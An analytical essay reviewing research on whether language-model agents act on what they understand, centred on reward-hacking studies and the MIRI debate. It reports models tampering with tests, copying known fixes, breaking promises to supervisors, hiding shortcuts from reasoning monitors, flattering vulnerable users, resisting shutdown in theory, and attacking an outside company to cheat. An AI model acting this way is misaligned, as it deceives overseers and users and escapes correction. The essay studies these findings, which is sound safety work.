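*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models given extra training to write flawed code also declared themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways. This suggests that models have something like a general idea of goodness, and that training on one kind of conduct can shift other conduct in the same direction. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result a positive update, "albeit a minor one." They doubt that the models' idea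 of goodness matches actual goodness, since it might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They add that a model can have the idea without being driven by it, and that a model is not firmly attached to good or bad conduct if light training can turn it from one to the other.

That last point is fair, but the result still supports the objection. It is evidence about how the models act as well as what they understand, because a human idea visibly organised what they did.

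How accurate the idea has to be depends on what developers are trying to build. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a superintelligence with almost all human values might produce a bad future if it lacked, say, a taste for novelty. Carlsmith roughly agrees when the AI reshapes the whole future to suit its values, but he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Similarly, an honest person who refuses to lie may still be safe to deal with even if their idea of honesty is slightly off. An image classifier can also misclassify a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus and still be reliable enough for real use.

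Yudkowsky expects this plan to fail too. In item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, he argues that accepting shutdown conflicts with pursuing almost any goal, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow itself to be shut down. Carlsmith agrees that an AI with long-term goals might search for a way around whatever its makers forbid. But he replies that nobody has shown that small flaws ruin obedience the way they may ruin a set of values.

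A member of Carlsmith's audience raised the harder problem that a classifier only responds to the images it gets, while a powerful AI may search through huge numbers of options and could find exactly the odd cases in which a learned rule fails. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason to be scared, though he was less sure that it applied to simple refusals. This is Goodhart's curse again, and it still depends on how hard the system searches.

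### Help and approval

A model may understand both what helps users and what pleases them, but training still has to favour one over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the data often fits both equally well. On Clearer Thinking, Soares imagines that none of the people who rated a model's answers was prone to psychosis. Their approval would be consistent with either a model that tries to help or one that flatters without limit. The difference would show only when a vulnerable user talked to the model. Soares says OpenAI told ChatGPT to flatter people less, and that this largely didn't work.

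Such a model may be doing just what its training rewarded, or it may have picked up a shallow drive to flatter. The difference hardly matters to the objection, because in both cases the model's understanding of real help did not determine what it did. This seems the strongest of the replies, because it assumes only that approval and help sometimes differ and that the ratings don't separate them, not that models are alien.

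It also describes a problem that developers can work on by collecting cases in which the two differ. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this sort of repair has a good record. They say that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Soares replies in the interview that more training tends to swap one set of odd drives for another. He cites Grok, the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an attempt to make it less "woke". Both kinds of repair work only on faults that someone notices, and flattery is hard to notice in ratings because the people it sways rate it highly.

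Flattery is also a clear case of AIs failing to act on what they understand. When chatbots are asked whether to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or to call them the chosen one, they recommend sleep. Yet in long conversations, some have encouraged such people's delusions. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as early evidence that an AI that knows what friendliness is won't necessarily act friendly. They admit that the model may instead lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation. The user would be no better off, but the behaviour would then be a lapse rather than the result of a competing drive.

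### What does good behaviour show?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that chatbots' good behaviour in most conversations reveals little about their motives, because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. A model can play a sea captain without becoming one. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...?*, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might do so because it likes bright colours, smooth arm movements or its owner's approving looks, and the barn would look the same in each case. Soares says that ordinary helpfulness is no evidence either way, and that people should study the edge cases. The supplement lists several, including cheating on coding tasks and attempted blackmail in a test.

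Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They argue that people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. They add that the behaviour in the supplement's list is recognisably human, pointing out that Hitler, for example, was a real person.

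The cookie comparison leaves out that nobody has trained the coworker to look generous. We also know a good deal about why people share food, because we are people. Even if a model had human drives, that would not be reassuring in itself. A commenter under the essay observed that one human with superhuman intelligence could also be a disaster.

But Soares goes too far in saying that good behaviour is no evidence, which would be true only if both theories made it equally likely. He counts breakdowns as evidence for odd drives, so if breakdowns are rarer than that theory implies, this should count somewhat against it. Carlsmith similarly argues that anyone who took Sydney, the Bing chatbot that alarmed many people in 2023, as bad news should take the later chatbots that don't behave like it as good news. He also notes that, as of late 2025, nobody had seen a model reason that its values were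 alien and that it should therefore take over.

The credit should depend on what the model was doing. Davis's dialogue opens with GPT-4 agreeing that a user may shut it down and change its goals. Another commenter points out that the user only typed a sentence about shutting it down and never tried to do it. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could write what an obedient assistant would say, which is evidence that it understands obedience. Evidence about how it acts has to come from cases where its choices have effects, such as work on a real codebase where it could either solve the problem honestly or cheat.

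## What do tests of language-model agents show?

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where an agent works on real files and automatic tests score the result. The agent can pass the tests by writing code that does the job, or by other means such as copying a known answer or tampering with the tests. Rogero, who gathered the findings for MIRI in September 2026, concludes that agents cheat in more sophisticated ways as they become more capable, that training reinforces cheating that succeeds, and that agents often escalate when developers block an easy way to cheat. The underlying studies mostly support these conclusions, but in some of them a modest fix nearly eliminated the cheating.

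### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Every job had an honest solution, but the working files also contained shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from worked examples, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL), cheated in 13.9 percent. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, not only in RL.

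*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which Rogero does not cite, comes closer to isolating the cause. It tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, wholly or partly by RL on problems such as maths and programming. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on programming tasks and 43 percent on others, such as customer service. Some of the increase comes from greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from cheating being rewarded in training and how much from the style of reasoning that RL instils.

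RL does not always have this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with RL, but they never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks. The research group EleutherAI tried many forms of RL on small Qwen 3 models and reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to cheat during training. Alibaba's Qwen team was using RL to train it to fix bugs in public software projects, where the official fix is often online. The team removed the obvious traces of these fixes beforehand, but late in training the model found new ways to retrieve them. The team then blocked such attempts and told the model each time that the action was prohibited. After improving the block, they checked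 runs by hand and found the cheating "effectively eliminated". The model kept learning, and the average length of its runs grew from 50 turns to 130.

Rogero's timeline includes the attempts to get around the block but omits that an improved version worked. The attempts support MIRI's view, because training found a high-scoring strategy that nobody wanted and that the team had already tried to prevent. The improved block's success shows that the fault was in the training environment, which the team could fix without giving up RL.

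RL might teach a model particular tricks or a general habit of pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the general habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the model's style changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. They applied this method to four snapshots from the RL run for OpenAI's model o3. The model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against company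 leaders, stayed much the same. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

In another of their tests, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

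Rogero describes the study as showing that o3 increasingly favoured the grader when human instructions conflicted with it. That is roughly right, but the study tested snapshots from a single run without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and it used mostly short programming tasks. The conflict was also between planted beliefs about what each party wanted, not between the grader and an actual instruction.

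The result is somewhat at odds with the evolution argument, because these snapshots increasingly pursued something close to their training signal. Pope's account could explain why humans turned out differently, since a language model has a concept of its grader, while ancestral humans had no concept of fitness. The result does little to help Yudkowsky's critics, because items 18 to 20 of *AGI Ruin* describe the dangers of a system that does pursue its signal. Højmark and colleagues add that their method cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

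Rogero bases the claim that reward hacking does not need RL on the pneumonia classifier that John Zech and colleagues studied in 2018. The classifier counts as an example on a broad definition, because it scored well in a way nobody intended. But it was trained on the right target, whether the patient had pneumonia, and it failed because hospital and disease were correlated in its training scans. Højmark and colleagues mention it alongside the agent rewarded for reaching a coin, which is an inner failure. The classifier could not tamper with its test or understand what doctors wanted. Its failure shows that training selects for whatever correlates with a high score, but does little to explain why an agent would cheat on a task it understands.

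Language models provide better evidence for Rogero's claim. DeepSeek-V3 cheated occasionally, and the earlier models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' pairs cheated before their RL reasoning training. RL seems to multiply a tendency to cheat that the models already have.

### Do instructions stop it?

The best-known test is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a programming task on which o3 often cheated and added various instructions to it. Without them, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. The rate was also 80 percent when METR asked o3 not to cheat, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. It was 70 percent both when METR asked o3 not to reward hack and when METR told it that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease.

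METR ran each version only 20 times, so a single run changes the rate by five percentage points, and the differences between versions may be chance. It also judged o3 by the plan in its first response, not by finished work. The results come from one task on which cheating was unusually common. Across a broad set of other software tasks, METR caught an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7 percent of runs.

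In the same work, METR asked o3, after it had produced a plan to cheat, whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This result is smaller but matters more for MIRI's argument. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners boat, which could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. The flattery cases showed the same gap between understanding and action, but here o3 itself acknowledged that its plan went against the user's intention, immediately after making it.

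More recent tests show that the wording can matter a great deal. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. They compared looser and stricter wordings, and also tried letting agents stop and call for a person.

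| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest wording, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording, large codebases | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording, large codebases | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call a person, large codebases | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call a person, large codebases | o3 | 49% | 12% |

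The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test. The option to call a person also gave the model an honest alternative when it was stuck, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. General appeals seem less effective. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and 57.1 percent of their runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

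Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit in each task and told models not to use it. This reduced cheating in every model except one that had rarely cheated before, but did not eliminate it. They point out that real developers could not write such specific prompts because they would not know every exploit in advance. Instructions therefore make a difference, but the most effective ones depend on someone having foreseen the problem. Giving agents an honest way out also worked. An agent that asks for a person to step in gives up the pass, so this result is evidence against the view that agents will do anything for a passing score.

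### Do abler models cheat more?

Rogero says that the results are mixed, and the three studies that most clearly disagree measured different things. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A second model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on real bugs from public projects, and classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor cut off access to the fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor's own model lost the most, 20.7 points. The drop did not grow from older to newer GPT models.

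On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of tasks drawn from large codebases. But the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. Their agents wrote whole programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, guided by tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two scores. Some of this difference came from deliberate cheating, such as programs that memorised the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tried to combine the features and lacked the skill would show the same difference, so the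 trend is weak evidence that more capable models are more honest.

Task difficulty may explain cheating better than a model's ability does. When Thaman made tasks harder to complete honestly and left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models cheated more often. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus 4.5 is too small to mean much alone, but the pattern across models is clear. According to Rogero, METR later found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one demanding set of tasks. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones, which more capable models tend to be given.

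Yudkowsky claimed that a stronger search finds smaller loopholes, which could be true even if cheating did not become more frequent. Two studies tested what happens when the same model searches harder. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models more room to reason before acting, and each model cheated more at the high setting than at the low one. But the effect was weak, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced cheating. Zhao and colleagues let agents revise their programs for longer. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests did not close, and in several cases the worst gaps widened. Both results somewhat support Yudkowsky's claim, but neither shows the steep decline that his worst case requires.

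### From cheating to other misconduct

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating can spread beyond the tasks where models learned it. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

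The same researchers reduced the spread by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated and training still rewarded it, but it now had permission to cheat. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that other researchers have found gaps in the protection. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several.

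The spread supports MIRI's view that a flawed score can do damage well beyond the behaviour it rewards. The remedy is harder to reconcile with MIRI's position. If a sentence permitting the behaviour changes what a model learns from the same reward, then the model generalises partly by what an action means to people, such as whether it breaks a rule, as Carlsmith's point about human ideas would suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers discovered this by experiment, and that a reward whose effects depend on a sentence in the prompt is not a precise tool for shaping motives.

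### Punishing the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often reveals cheating. In Thaman's tests, where such reasoning was visible, it contained an explicit justification in 72 percent of the cases of cheating. Item 27 of *AGI Ruin* warns against training a model against any detector of bad thoughts, for example by penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Such training partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In Yudkowsky's words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

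*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like progress to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

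This is close to what item 27 predicts, and Rogero cites a similar 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. A penalty on certain words will teach a model to leave them out whatever its motives, so the episode does not show that the model intended to hide anything. Either way, a monitor that reads the reasoning no longer sees those words. But developers can avoid this mistake. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, and METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring, rather than punishing the model for getting caught.

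### Other explanations

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear tasks. On certain METR tasks, o3 consistently described its shortcuts as what the user wanted, and METR acknowledges that models may treat some tests as games in which unusual solutions are welcome. A programmer who found an existing fix for a bug would normally use it, so Cursor's 63 percent counts as cheating only because the benchmark was meant to measure something else. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that their tasks may contain ambiguities they missed, but for most tasks at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests that the intention was clear enough to recognize. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for cheating on ImpossibleBench, where the instructions specified which side of the conflict to follow, or for cheating by a model that describes its own plan as going against the user's wishes.

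Another explanation is that faulty tests cause the cheating, as Krakovna and colleagues argued for earlier game-playing programs. Thaman's results support this explanation well. Stricter checks and tighter limits on file access cut cheating from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but this also made agents worse at tasks that could be solved honestly.

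Repairs fix only the faults that someone has found, and Thaman expects them to help less as models improve. Rogero describes how models at OpenAI misused an internal system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 revealed it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to misuse the system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. This case, at a leading developer that had just tried to fix the problem, is the best evidence for Rogero's claim about escalation.

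Cheating could also be a habit from one stage of training. METR points out that its tests are probably more like the environments where models learn by RL to get high scores than the ones where they learn to follow people's wishes. If so, METR leaves open the possibility that teaching models to follow people's wishes in a wider range of settings might be enough to stop the cheating. This explanation fits the facts that Anthropic removed misconduct from chats but not from complex tasks, and that the o3 snapshots had no safety training.

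Agents also game their tasks outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Coding for a user closely resembles coding for a grader, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks outside programming provide better evidence that the behaviour generalises. Cheating on those tasks also rose after RL, though by far less than in code.
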